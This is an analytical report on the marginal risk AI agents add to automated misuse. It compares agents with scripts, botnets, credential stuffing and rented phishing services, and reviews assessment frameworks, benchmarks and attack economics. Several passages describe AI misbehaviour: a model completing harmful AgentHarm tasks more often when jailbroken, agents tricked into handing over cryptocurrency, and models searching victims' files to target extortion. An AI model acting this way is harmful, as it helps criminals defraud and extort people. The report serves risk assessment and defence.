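# How much AI agents add to automated misuse beyond conventional programming

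## Conventional automation and language-model agents

Automated misuse is the deliberate use of software to do harm faster, or to more people, than anyone could by hand. Examples include spam, online fraud, break-ins to computer systems and the mass registration of fake accounts. People with modest programming skills were automating all of these long before large language models, which are trained on huge amounts of text and produce writing and computer code in response to written instructions. Since about 2023, developers have turned language models into agents by connecting them to tools such as a web browser, so that the models can act on a computer as well as write.

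The marginal risk of AI agents is the harm expected with them minus the harm expected without them, given the tools and defences that exist anyway. A sceptic can argue that agents add little, because scripts and bought tools already do the same things. Judging that argument requires knowing roughly how the older tools work, what they cost and where they fail.

This section concerns people who deliberately use agents to do harm. It does not cover accidents or attacks on other people's agents. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a survey of about 177,000 published tools for agents, mentions examples of both: agents that deleted live databases by mistake, and agents that criminals manipulated into handing over cryptocurrency.

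### Scripts, bots and scanners

Conventional automation is software that follows rules its programmer set in advance. It includes scripts, bots and vulnerability scanners. A script is a short program that carries out a fixed series of steps, such as sending the same message to every address on a list. A bot runs unattended and does over a network what a user would otherwise do, such as posting in a forum or signing up for an account. A vulnerability scanner contacts many computers or web pages and compares their responses with a stored catalogue of known weaknesses.

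A conventional program's rules can be elaborate, with thousands of branches and some randomness, but the programmer has to foresee each kind of situation. If a website adds a page to its sign-up form, a script written for the old form stops or types into the wrong boxes. A bot that can get past one kind of puzzle gets stuck when a forum switches to another. A scanner misses any flaw its catalogue doesn't describe, and raises a false alarm when a harmless page matches an entry.

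The Morris worm of November 1988 is an early example of how far a program following fixed rules can spread, and how those rules can fail when their author misjudges the conditions. Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student, released a program that copied itself from machine to machine without human help. Within hours it had reportedly infected up to 6,000 of the about 60,000 computers on the Internet, according to *Computer Security*, a 1989 report for the US Congress by Hoy, Brewer and colleagues. According to the Second Circuit's opinion in *United States v. Morris* (1991), the worm asked each machine whether it already had a copy, but Morris feared that defenders would fake a "yes", so he had the worm copy itself anyway one time in seven when it got that answer. He had badly underestimated how often machines would be asked, so copies piled up and machines crashed. When he and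 a friend sent out instructions for stopping the worm, the network was too clogged to deliver them in time.

The Mirai botnet did far more in 2016 with a cruder method. A botnet is a collection of infected devices under one attacker's control, and Mirai's owners used theirs to knock websites offline by flooding them with traffic. Bursztein's *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet* reports that the first version got into home routers and cameras by trying a fixed list of 64 factory-set logins, which was enough to infect 65,000 devices on the first day and over 600,000 at the peak. Mirai's three creators were 20 and 21 when they pleaded guilty in December 2017, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Charges and Guilty Pleas in Three Computer Crime Cases*.

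These two cases help define "ordinary programming skill" as the ability to write and adapt scripts and use published tools, but not to discover new security flaws. Morris had more skill than that, since he found the flaws himself. Mirai's creators also looked for undisclosed flaws, but their first version did not depend on any. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) concluded that "novice malicious techniques" could threaten even some very well-defended targets. Others copied the published code with mixed results. Bursztein notes that few of the copies grew large enough to take down a major website, and one variant, which its author meant to take silent control of routers, instead knocked 900,000 German routers offline.

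Automated testing of leaked passwords takes even less skill. The attacker buys usernames and passwords stolen from one company and has a program try them at others, which works because many people reuse them. In November 2022, a group of young Americans used this method to get into about 60,000 accounts at a betting website and stole about $600,000, according to *Third Defendant Sentenced To Prison For Hacking Fantasy Sports And Betting Website* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York). *New York Attorney General James Alerts 17 Companies to "Credential Stuffing" Cyberattacks* (Dissent, 2022) reported that an official investigation had found more than 1.1 million accounts compromised in the same way.

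In the betting case, investigators found nearly 40 million username and password pairs on one defendant's computer, along with about 700 configuration files. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York explains in *Wisconsin Man Charged With Hacking Fantasy Sports And Betting Website* that the attack programs needed a file made for the particular website. The passwords worked anywhere that people had reused them, but someone had to adapt the software to each new target. Programs that follow fixed rules can therefore be used on an enormous scale when targets are alike, but they require more human work when targets differ.

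That someone need not be a programmer. Websites use CAPTCHAs, typically pictures of distorted letters, to keep bots out. *Re: CAPTCHAs* (Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues, 2010) studied the businesses that solved them for a fee. Software solvers kept breaking as sites changed their puzzles. The team bought a $540 forum-spamming program whose 2008 version could solve the standard puzzles of several major forum packages. By 2010, all but one of the major packages had changed their puzzles, and the program could no longer solve them. Human solvers cost customers as little as $1 per thousand puzzles. Some of the workers earned $0.50 per thousand, compared with the $10 common in 2007.

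Motoyama and colleagues compared a solving service's options of developing software or paying people. If a new software solver costs $10,000 to develop, the same money buys 20 million correct answers from people at $0.50 per thousand. A solver that gets 30% of puzzles right would need over 65 million attempts to match that, and the website would probably have changed its puzzles long before then. The spamming program ended up using software for the puzzles it could still solve and paid humans for the rest. The baseline for any comparison with agents is therefore software plus very cheap human labor for the parts that software could not handle, rather than software alone.

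### The agent loop

An agent handles unforeseen cases differently from a conventional program. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, a study of generative AI in the criminal underground, trace agentic coding tools to two developments. Developers trained models to mix function calls, which are structured requests such as "read this file", into their ordinary output. They also built software around the models to find these requests and carry them out. Toner, Bansemer and colleagues (2024), in *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World*, a workshop report on agents, call this software scaffolding, and it is often quite simple.

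The scaffolding sends the model a goal, a description of the available tools and a record of events so far. The model outputs a request to use a tool, for example to open a web page. The scaffolding opens the page, adds its contents to the record and sends everything back to the model, which selects the next step based on the result. This loop repeats until the model signals that the task is finished, the model gets stuck or a person stops it.

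The programmer of a language-model agent supplies a goal and some tools instead of writing out the steps. If a library moves its online form for renewing books, a script written for the old address gets an error message and stops. An agent gets the same message, but the model can read it, go to the library's front page and look for the new form, even though nobody wrote a rule for that situation.

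An agent's capabilities depend heavily on those tools. Stein sorts them into perception tools, which read data, reasoning tools, which analyse it, and action tools, which change something outside the agent by editing a file, sending an email or making a payment. Action tools grew from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026, though downloads are only a rough guide to what agents were doing. Much of the growth came from general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer. These are also the tools that least confine an agent to a fixed list of permitted steps.

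An agent is more flexible than a script, but it has to run the model at every step and can go wrong at any of them, whereas a working script can repeat the same task a million times for almost nothing. If each step succeeds 95% of the time, independently of the others, an agent completes a 20-step task only about 36% of the time, compared with 82% if each step succeeds 99% of the time. This calculation underestimates agents that can notice a mistake and go back, but it shows why small gains in reliability make a large difference to long tasks. In 2024, Toner and colleagues asked an agent to reserve a particular book at a particular library branch, and it reserved the wrong book at the wrong branch. They judged the agents of the time not particularly useful. That judgment soon became outdated, and by early 2026 Stein was describing research agents that keep track of long projects and make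 steady progress on them.

Agents can run conventional tools such as scanners and scripts rather than replace them. The model decides when to run each tool and what to do with its output. So a comparison of agents with scanners is often a comparison of a model with a person using the same scanner.

### Build-time and run-time use

People often group three different situations under AI-assisted misuse. In the first, a programmer writes the code by hand, without a model. In the second, build-time use, a model writes some or all of the code, but the finished program runs without it. In the third, run-time use, a model makes decisions while the activity is under way.

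An agent can be distinguished from conventional automation by whether it would stop working if the model became unavailable halfway through a task. An agent operating a browser would stop, while a spam script that a chatbot wrote last week would keep running. Although a chatbot wrote it, the script is conventional automation, which follows fixed rules and has trouble when web pages change.

Calling a system an agent does not establish whether an attack uses a model at build time or at run time. If someone has a coding agent write a password-testing program, that is build-time use for the attack, however freely the agent acted while writing the code. A program that calls a model to word each message but otherwise follows fixed rules makes narrow run-time use of the model without being an agent. Some cases are harder to classify, such as a chatbot that suggests tactics or bits of code to a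 human hacker. The model is in use during the attack, but the human makes the decisions. Toner and colleagues, who give this example, place it low on their scale of agency because nothing happens unless the human acts on the advice.

Using a model to write a program could add to harm by reducing the skill and labour needed, but it doesn't change how the program behaves afterwards. A model used while the program runs could also take over work for which criminals have so far needed a person, such as answering a victim's unexpected question. The distinction is less clear in practice if a model can fix a broken script within minutes of a website changing, because the attacker then gets much of an agent's adaptability while paying for the model only when something breaks. The software CAPTCHA solvers of 2010 were less competitive than human labour partly because each new one took a skilled developer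 to build.

AI help with writing code has also become a normal part of programming. Hughes and colleagues describe how chatbots first replaced programmers' cheat sheets and question-and-answer sites, and tools that edit whole projects came later. Stein found signs of AI assistance in 6% of new servers for agent tools in January 2025 and in 62% of those created in February 2026. People who build tools for AI agents are surely keener on AI than most programmers, so these percentages will not hold for programmers in general, but the upward trend probably does. An assessment that compares agents with a programmer who has no AI help uses a baseline that fits fewer and fewer programmers, and it will credit agents with gains that ordinary coding assistants already provide.

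### Crime-as-a-service

Would-be criminals can commit many offences without programming, because others sell or rent out the tools, access and support they need, an arrangement known as crime-as-a-service. According to Hughes and colleagues, early criminal tools were hard to use, so a second market developed in helping customers set them up, and sellers later found it more profitable to package the tool and the help as a service. Suppliers also specialised, with some groups breaking into systems and selling the access while others rented out botnets. Some kinds of cybercrime came to need only a few low-paid workers with almost no technical skill, and most kinds now use ready-made material that circulates online.

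Criminals can rent tools for phishing, the use of fake messages and websites to trick people into giving up passwords. *Les autorités allemandes font tomber Kratos* (Claessens, 2026) reports that in July 2026 German and American authorities took down Kratos, a phishing platform that had been rented to more than 1,800 criminals and supplied 15,000 campaigns a month. *Interpol Dismantles SniperDz Phishing-as-a-Service Platform* (Poireault, 2026) reports that SniperDz, another rented service, had run for about a decade when an Interpol-led operation dismantled it, so it began well before chatbots could write phishing pages.

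Other offences are sold in much the same way. After Mirai's code became public, booter services used it to attack websites for paying customers, and Bursztein reports that the creator of one variant confessed to taking $10,000 from a Liberian internet provider to attack its competitors. The betting-site hackers sold access to the accounts they had broken into, so their customers didn't even have to test passwords.

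Europol, the European Union's police agency, has said that such services let beginners mount attacks "on a scale disproportionate to their technical capability", as quoted by IBTimes UK. Europol's *Organised crime online* describes a pro-Russian group, targeted in a July 2025 police operation, whose sympathisers used automated tools to flood websites with traffic despite having no sophisticated technical skills. This is good evidence that unskilled people can carry out such attacks, but it doesn't show how many would-be offenders still give up because the services cost too much or are too hard to find.

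A customer who rents a phishing kit doesn't need to write code, so a model that can write it adds little. Agents might instead help with the tasks the kit doesn't handle. Hughes and colleagues point out that a key obstacle to growth for many criminal businesses is automating the "boring" part of the job. This includes administration, dealing with customers and cashing out (turning stolen accounts or data into money they can spend), all of which police and infrastructure providers try to make harder.

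## How a marginal-risk assessment is done

The argument that agents add little to automated misuse has three premises:

1. People with ordinary programming skill can already automate the harmful activity.
2. Those who want to do it have that skill, or can buy the result from someone who does.
3. An agent does it no better, no more cheaply and no more widely.

If all three are true of an activity, agents add almost nothing to it. But they may be true of only some activities, so nobody can settle the argument for misuse as a whole. The sceptic's case seems strong for testing leaked passwords, since cheap software already does it in bulk and criminals sell the passwords. It seems weak for holding a long conversation with a fraud victim, because no programmer can write a rule for everything the victim might say.

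Each premise also needs its own kind of evidence. To test whether ordinary programmers can automate an activity, researchers can give scripts, scanners and bought tools the same task as an agent. Past cases also help. For example, a short list of factory-set passwords was enough to build the huge Mirai botnet. Evidence on whether would-be offenders have the skill, or can buy it, comes from criminal forums, prices and court records, and from experiments in which beginners try a task with and without AI. Court records are a biased sample, because they cover people who managed to commit the crime and leave out everyone who gave up. Testing whether an agent is better or cheaper requires a direct comparison that includes costs, and finding out whether criminals use it more widely requires evidence from real incidents.

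Agents can add a lot to misuse even when good tools are already easy to buy, so showing that a script could do the same job doesn't settle how much an agent adds. Someone with a working script may switch to an agent that needs half the upkeep and spend the time saved on attacking more people. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), draft guidance from the US standards agency, advises developers to compare a model with the tools attackers already have, and then to consider whether the model would let attackers act on a larger scale, more often, more cheaply or more effectively.

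### The six steps

The best-known procedure for answering them comes from Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They wrote it for open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can download, run and modify them. Once that has happened, the developer can't take the model back or see what people do with it. The procedure borrows from threat modelling in computer security, and has six steps:

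1. **Threat.** Say who would misuse the model, with what resources and in what way.
2. **Existing risk.** Describe how much of this harm already happens without the model.
3. **Existing defences.** Describe what already limits the harm, from spam filters to criminal law.
4. **Evidence of marginal risk.** Show what the model adds, given those risks and defences.
5. **Ease of defending.** Consider how defenders could respond to whatever is new.
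6. **Uncertainty and assumptions.** State what the conclusion depends on.

Much of the assessment happens in the middle steps, which check whether the risk exists without the model and whether existing defences handle it. A model that gives out biological facts also found on Wikipedia duplicates an existing risk. If it writes a phishing email that a filter would catch regardless of who wrote it, an existing defence handles the risk. The marginal risk is what remains after both checks.

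Kapoor and colleagues then checked how fully seven published studies, each on a different commonly discussed kind of misuse, had covered the six steps. Only a 2023 study by Thiel and colleagues of computer-generated child sexual abuse material covered them all. The other six studies were incomplete, and four of them contained no evidence of marginal risk.

Musser's 2023 study of disinformation showed that language models make propaganda cheaper to write, but it did not cover the cost of distributing it, which includes running fake accounts and getting past moderators. Kapoor and colleagues thought that distribution probably costs far more than writing. If so, even free text would save a propagandist little. An agent might save more than a chatbot, since running accounts requires acting on a computer, but that would need its own evidence.

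Kapoor and colleagues note that an incomplete study can still be right. However, it can't show on its own that open models increase harm to society. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with existing tools and other models.

### Two worked cases

Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to two cases and reached very different verdicts. One was automated vulnerability detection, the use of software to find security flaws in other software. The possible attackers ranged from lone hackers to states, and they had long had automated tools. These included fuzzers, which feed a program large amounts of odd input to see whether it malfunctions, and Metasploit, a free security-testing package. Defenders could run such tools on their own systems first, and many companies paid outsiders to report flaws.

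Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk from open models to be low. They knew of no evidence that criminals had succeeded in automating this work with them, although sellers on the dark web advertised tools that supposedly did. They also saw ways for defenders to benefit, and other researchers had already used a language model to make a popular fuzzer cover more code.

The other case was altered intimate images, meaning sexual pictures made of a real person without their consent. People had already used Photoshop for this for years, and by 2020 a bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women with simpler machine-learning techniques. But users could adapt an open image model to depict a specific person, and once somebody had shared the adapted model, people without expertise found it much easier to use than Photoshop. Several incidents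 had already caused clear harm. Many of the models ran on an ordinary laptop or phone, so there was no realistic way to stop them spreading. Platforms could still remove the images and the adapted models, but Kapoor and colleagues doubted that this would be enough and judged the marginal risk considerable.

A sceptic in 2022 could have said "Photoshop already does this" as accurately as "fuzzers already do this", because both activities were possible without AI. The two cases differed on the other premises. Making convincing images in Photoshop takes practice that many of the people who wanted them presumably lacked, and the new models removed that obstacle. People who hunted for software flaws mostly had the skill already, and the models of early 2024 did not do the work noticeably better than their existing tools.

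The low rating for vulnerability detection is now out of date. Kapoor and colleagues had assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that improving models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. A year later, Guo, Potter and colleagues cited AI systems that had found and patched previously unknown flaws in real software, and attackers who had begun to use language models to look for flaws (*Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, 2025). They expected AI to favour attackers in the short term, and hacking experiments since then have strengthened the evidence that AI can find previously unknown flaws. Because Kapoor and colleagues wrote down their assumptions, readers can easily see which parts of the verdict needed to be reconsidered.

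Kapoor and colleagues admit three limits to the framework. It provides no way to weigh marginal risks against the benefits of publishing a model or the downsides of withholding it, so it isn't enough to determine whether a developer should publish. It covers only the kinds of misuse that people have already thought of. It can also show that several parties need to act together, as model developers and social media platforms would to limit intimate images, but it can't make them do so.

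### What changes for agents

The six steps also apply to agents, but an assessor has to specify several things that can stay vague in a decision about publishing model parameters.

The result of an assessment depends on which actor it considers. A beginner might gain a great deal from an agent that only does what an expert's own scripts already do, while the expert gains nothing. An expert can also gain more than a beginner, if the agent makes mistakes that only the expert spots. NIST recommends treating the same capability as a separate threat when a criminal organisation uses it and when a state does, and listing every task in the chain that leads to harm. A model often helps with only a few of those tasks. An assessment that looked only at making a phishing page, which a rented kit already does, would miss any help the model gives with the other tasks.

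The baseline of existing risk has to include everything criminals use now, including cheap human labour such as the workers who solved CAPTCHAs. The assessor also has to separate AI use at build time from AI use at run time. When the question is what run-time agents add, the baseline includes the harm from any spam script that an ordinary chatbot can write and that then runs by itself.

Some existing defences work equally well whatever is behind the attack. A limit on how many accounts one phone number can open applies to a person, a script or an agent. Other defences have worked because scripts are brittle. A website that stops bots by rearranging its sign-up form will probably get less protection against an agent that can read the new form. An assessment of agents should therefore identify which kind of defence is limiting harm now.

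Direct evidence of marginal risk should include the cost per attempt as well as the success rate. Suppose, with made-up figures, that an agent costs 50 cents per attempt and succeeds 5% of the time, while a script costs a tenth of a cent and succeeds once in 5,000 attempts. The agent succeeds 250 times as often, but each success costs $10 with the agent and $5 with the script. An attacker with unlimited targets would do better with the script. But with only a few hundred targets, the script would probably never succeed, and the agent would be worth the money.

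The number of attempts depends in turn on how much human supervision the agent needs. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) separates "uplift", in which AI helps a person carry out an attack, from "autonomy", in which AI carries out the attack from start to finish. If each attempt takes ten minutes to check, one person can manage about 50 in a working day, however little the model costs. If the agent needs no checking, the same person can run thousands. Two agents with the same success rate can therefore add very different amounts of harm.

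*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes an experimental design that can separate these effects. One group of people does a task with web search and other ordinary resources but no AI, a second group does it with AI, and the AI also does it alone. The difference between the two groups' results is the uplift. The AI-alone condition shows whether people contributed anything or merely passed on the model's output. For agents, this measures how much supervision they need. To test the sceptical argument, the group without AI would also need scripts, scanners and tools that criminals can buy, because a comparison with web search alone would overstate what the agent adds.

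The last two steps, on future defences and uncertainty, are harder for agents because an agent can improve without any change to the model inside it. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend varying the tools and surrounding software, the amount of computing power and the users' experience with the model, since any of these can increase uplift. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* adds that people can modify an open-weight model after its release in ways that weaken its protections, so a comparison on release day is not enough to establish how much harm will follow. Assessors should therefore date their findings on an agent and describe the set-up they tested.

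### Choosing a baseline

Marginal risk is a difference from a baseline, so its size depends on which baseline the assessor chooses. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, describe four baselines in use for AI: human performance on a task, the world at some earlier date, the company's own previous model, and a competitor's model. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes the same mixture and notes that companies share no common baseline. Companies can also be vague about which baseline they mean. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* reviews developers' safety policies and finds them inconsistent about whether the baseline is a world without modern AI or one that includes the most dangerous models already available.

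The choice of baseline can reverse the conclusion of a marginal-risk assessment. For example, a new agent might be slightly better at fraud than last year's agent, which was itself much better than anything before it. The new agent's marginal risk is then small compared with last year's agent but large compared with scripts and paid workers. Both results are correct. The first may matter to a company deciding whether to release one more model, while a legislator who wants to know how agents have changed the level of fraud needs the second.

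Competitors' models are the most disputed baseline. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks in October 2025 referred to it, explicitly or implicitly. OpenAI's framework, for example, allowed the company to reduce its protections if another developer had released a similarly capable model without comparable ones, provided that this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. There is some logic in this, because if criminals can get the same help elsewhere, one company's precautions may inconvenience its customers without protecting anyone.

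Williams and colleagues reply that companies are poorly placed to judge a rival's model, since they often can't see its protections and have trouble assessing even their own. Some harms also grow with the number of people who use risky models, so a second model can add to the harm even if it is no more capable than the first. They point out that an airline regulator would hardly accept weaker safety measures from one company because a competitor had caused more deaths. Meta's framework raised a further difficulty because it treated a model as reaching the company's highest risk threshold only if a threat would not occur without that particular model. Under a literal reading of this rule, two equally dangerous models could each fall below the threshold because the other existed.

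If the baseline moves with each new model, small increases in risk can add up, which *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls a "slippery slope" for open-weight releases. The natural baseline for measuring what agents add beyond conventional programming is a world with scripts, bought tools and paid human help but no language models. Numerical models such as *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) also start from a world without significant use of AI. But fewer and fewer programmers work without AI help, so it makes sense to report two margins, one over conventional automation and one over a person with an ordinary coding assistant.

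Whatever the baseline, the assessment should give its result as an amount of harm, not only as a percentage. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) notes that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. This is a reason for caution with the ratio that Vaccaro and colleagues prefer, which is people's performance with AI divided by their performance without it. The ratio is easy to understand and allows comparisons between unlike tasks. But raising a success rate from 0.1% to 0.5% gives a ratio of 5, while raising it from 40% to 80% gives a ratio of only 2 and produces a hundred times as many extra successes over the same number of attempts. If nobody succeeds without AI, the ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat that as a warning that AI has made something newly possible, which is useful to know, but an infinite ratio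 doesn't show how much harm will follow.

### Why benchmark scores are not marginal risk

Much of the published evidence on harmful agents comes from benchmarks, standard sets of tasks for comparing models. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) presents 110 explicitly malicious tasks in 11 categories, including fraud, cybercrime and harassment, and expands them to 440 by varying the wording and the amount of help. Each original task requires an agent to use two to eight tools. The tools are imitations, so no email is actually sent. A scoring program checks whether the agent took the right actions and gives partial credit, and another model judges narrow points such as whether a message is on topic.

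*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o completed 48–55% of the harmful tasks in *AgentHarm* without any attempt to bypass its safety training, and 73% with a general-purpose jailbreak, a piece of text written to bypass that training. These figures are good evidence that the model's refusals were unreliable. They measure absolute capability, or how often this agent does what the task asks. A marginal measure would subtract what a person with conventional tools achieves on the same tasks, and *AgentHarm* does not include that comparison.

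In one task, the agent has to find a seller of forged passports and email an order, which requires running a search, opening a page and sending a message. Anybody who can use a browser and email could do the same in a few minutes, so an agent that scores full marks adds very little to that person's abilities. The test leaves out the hard parts of the crime, such as finding a seller who isn't a swindler or a police officer and using the passport without being arrested. Andriushchenko and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks are relatively easy and that, with imitation tools, they are only "proxies" for harm. They also wrote a harmless version of each task, which gives a baseline for the model's competence and shows how much of a low score comes from refusals, but doesn't measure what criminals could do without the model.

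A low benchmark score can also accompany a large marginal risk. Suppose an agent succeeds in 3% of its attempts at some fraud task. If each attempt costs almost nothing and no earlier method worked at all, a million attempts would add 30,000 successful frauds. *AgentHarm* gives one of the figures needed for this assessment, the cost per attempt. In September 2024, a run through its public test tasks cost $1–$4 with GPT-4o, or roughly a cent per task. Attempts on the real internet would cost more because they involve longer pages and exchanges with people.

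Benchmarks also rank models differently. Li and colleagues catalogued 40 safety benchmarks for agents and found that most use closed, artificial environments. They ran twelve models on four benchmarks and measured agreement between the rankings on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). Agreement was 0.10, no better than chance. Some disagreement is unsurprising because the four benchmarks cover different risks, and a model may be good at refusing criminals' requests but bad at resisting hidden instructions on a web page. Still, a model's rank on one benchmark is a poor guide to its overall safety, let alone to how much harm it adds.

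Real-world evidence can have the same defect. Guo and colleagues set out to measure marginal risk by dividing cyberattacks into seven steps and grading AI's effect on each, from "no demonstrated effect" to large-scale use in real attacks. The grades mostly reflect whether and how widely attackers use AI, so a step can get the top grade even if attackers would have managed it just as well with their old tools. Guo and colleagues also cite studies in which social engineering, or manipulating people into helping an attacker, rose by 135% after the arrival of ChatGPT, and voice phishing by 260%. Those increases are consistent with a large marginal effect, but a before-and-after comparison can't separate AI's effect from that of other changes in the same period, such as changes in the supply of stolen data or the number of people being counted as victims.

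### An invented example

The following figures are invented to show how the calculation works. Suppose criminals attempt a type of fraud 1,000 times each month with conventional tools. They succeed 2% of the time, and each success costs the victim $500. The expected monthly loss is 1,000 × 0.02 × $500 = $10,000.

Agents then become available. They are no more persuasive than the old tools, but they need less work, so criminals make three times as many attempts. Later, banks and websites respond with better checks that halve the success rate.

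| Situation | Attempts | Success rate | Loss per success | Total loss | Marginal loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without agents | 1,000 | 2% | $500 | $10,000 | – |
| With agents | 3,000 | 2% | $500 | $30,000 | $20,000 |
| With agents and better defences | 3,000 | 1% | $500 | $15,000 | $5,000 |

An experiment that measured only the success rate per attempt would show no uplift in the second situation, although losses have tripled. An investigator who counted every fraud involving an agent would overstate the uplift. If the criminals had switched to agents for all their attempts, the investigator would count $30,000 in losses, but $10,000 of that would have been lost without agents.

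The choice of baseline changes the answer here too. Suppose ordinary chatbots had already raised the number of attempts to 2,000 by helping criminals write scripts. Losses before agents appeared would then have been $20,000, and agents would have added $10,000. The margin over a world without language models would still be $20,000.

The bottom row also assumes that the banks improved their checks because of agents. In that case, the world without agents still has a 2% success rate and losses of $10,000, so the margin is $5,000. If the banks had been planning the new checks anyway, the success rate without agents would also have fallen to 1%, and losses to $5,000. The margin would then be $10,000, even though the number of observable frauds is the same. The $5,000 margin also leaves out what the banks spent on the new checks and the trouble those checks caused honest customers.

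## The economics of mass and targeted attacks

In 2010, close to two billion people used the internet. Many neglected basic security precautions, yet only a small fraction seemed to come to harm in any year. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (Herley, 2010) offers an economic explanation. Criminals who want money attack only where they expect to earn more than they spend, and most people are not worth the effort of an individual attack. This contradicts the usual assumption that an attacker keeps trying until he finds a person's weakness. If the effort of individual attacks has protected most people, agents that reduce it could do a lot of harm without enabling any new kind of crime.

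### Scalable and targeted attacks

Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, divided attacks into scalable and targeted ones, based on how their cost grows with the number of people attacked. The cost of a scalable attack hardly grows. Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks*, a report on his talk, gives the example of phishing, where sending ten million emails costs barely more than sending five million once the equipment is in place. A targeted attack needs separate effort for each victim, so attacking twice as many people costs twice as much.

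Either kind of attacker's income is a product of three numbers:

income = people attacked × yield × average value per victim

An attack's yield is the share of the people it reaches who fall for it. Herley's example is a spam campaign that sent 350 million emails and earned $2,800. If the campaign only broke even, it also cost $2,800. For the same money, a targeted attacker who spends an hour on each person, at the US minimum wage, can reach 386 people. The spammer reaches about 900,000 times as many.

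To earn as much, the targeted attacker has to make up for this gap with a higher yield, more valuable victims or both. If the spammer reaches 10,000 times as many people and the targeted attacker's victims are worth 1,000 times as much, her yield must be at least 10 times his. Yields on mass attacks can be so low that she might sometimes earn as much without more valuable victims. Herley cites a yield of 8 in 100 million for pharmacy spam, which would mean 28 sales from 350 million emails. She could match those sales by persuading 28 of her 386 people, or about 7%.

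The targeted attacker would earn only the minimum wage, and Herley expected her position to get worse. When many criminals automate an attack on the same thing, such as email passwords, the supply rises and the price falls. The mass attacker can respond by sending out more attacks. The targeted attacker still has to spend as much time on each victim, so she needs victims worth much more than average.

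Choosing victims helps a targeted attacker only if value is concentrated in a few people and she can tell who they are. Wealth and fame are both concentrated and fairly visible, which helps her and also benefits nearly everyone else, since she ignores them. Herley puts the share of Americans with above-average wealth below 2%. That looks too low, but his argument depends only on the share being small.

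### Attacks that do not pay

Many technically possible attacks therefore hardly ever happen. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) illustrates this with people who use their dog's name as a password. A criminal who learned the name could sometimes get into a bank account, but learning a million dogs' names would cost far more than the accounts would bring in.

Much of the cost lies in telling profitable victims from unprofitable ones. In *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, Herley supposes that one person in 10,000 would be profitable to attack and that the criminal needs one attack in 20 to succeed. The criminal then needs a clue about 500 times as common among profitable victims as among everyone else. For comparison, a positive mammogram is only about 14.5 times as common among women with breast cancer as among those without it, and doctors have had decades of data. A criminal with a weaker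 clue either loses money on unprofitable victims or attacks only the few who are obviously profitable.

This weakens the sceptical argument in one respect. Sceptics are right that a programmer could have written software to exploit dogs' names at any time, but the software was useless without information that only costly human effort could provide. Similarly, an agent that carries out an attack in a laboratory shows that the attack is possible, but many possible attacks have never been profitable.

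### Breadth and depth together

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, asked which unprofitable attacks language models might make profitable. They used a simple model of an attack's value to a criminal who wants money:

value = (profit per exploit × number of people affected) − cost of finding the flaw and building the exploit

An exploit is a working method of taking advantage of a security flaw. The cost of developing one is mostly fixed, because someone has to understand a program before finding its flaws, whether it has a thousand users or a million. Criminals have therefore targeted popular software and treated all their victims alike. Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, suits this approach because nearly everyone wants their files back. An attacker could run the same cheap attack on millions of people or put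 a lot of work into attacking one bank.

Carlini and colleagues argue that language models allow attacks to be both mass and targeted. Cheaper searching lowers the fixed cost, which could make it worth attacking software with few users. Models can also search what each victim has and identify what that person would pay for, which raises the profit per exploit. In Herley's terms, the model makes visible value that a person would have needed hours to find.

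An attack of this kind is still not scalable by Herley's definition. The model has to read each victim's files, so the total cost rises in proportion to the number of victims. But the cost per victim might fall from an hour's wages to a few cents. That would make it profitable to attack the many people who are worth more than a few cents to an attacker but less than an hour's wages.

Carlini and colleagues tested the first route on 200 small browser extensions with fewer than 1,000 users each. A model reported flaws in 54 of them, and human checkers confirmed 19, three of them serious. Running the model cost $270, or $90 per serious flaw. Carlini and colleagues called this prohibitively expensive, noting that companies with millions of users paid an average of $501 to people who reported one common type of web flaw. If a flaw's value were proportional to the number of users, a flaw worth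 $501 in a program with a million users would be worth about 50 cents in one with a thousand.

Carlini and colleagues also argued that models' mistakes matter little to criminals, because if 10% of attempts fail, the attacker loses only 10% of the value. This holds when failures are easy to spot and do the attacker little harm. In their test, 35 of the 54 reports were wrong, and people had to check every report to find out which. The researchers expected later models to do this checking.

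The cost of searching has since fallen. *Taint-Style Vulnerability Detection and Confirmation for Node.js Packages Using LLM Agent Reasoning* (2026) reports an average model cost of about 9 cents per software package, including attempts to confirm the flaws. The figure a year earlier was $1.35 per extension, but the two studies covered different software and used different methods, so the ratio is only a rough guide. At 9 cents, the model cost is no longer a serious obstacle to searching software that hardly anyone uses.

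### The Enron comparison

For the second route, Carlini and colleagues compared language models with conventional software on the same task. They used about half a million emails belonging to 150 employees of Enron, the collapsed American energy company, as a stand-in for what a criminal might find on victims' computers. The conventional software was a commercial Google tool that companies use to stop confidential data from leaking. Precision is the share of a tool's finds that are genuine.

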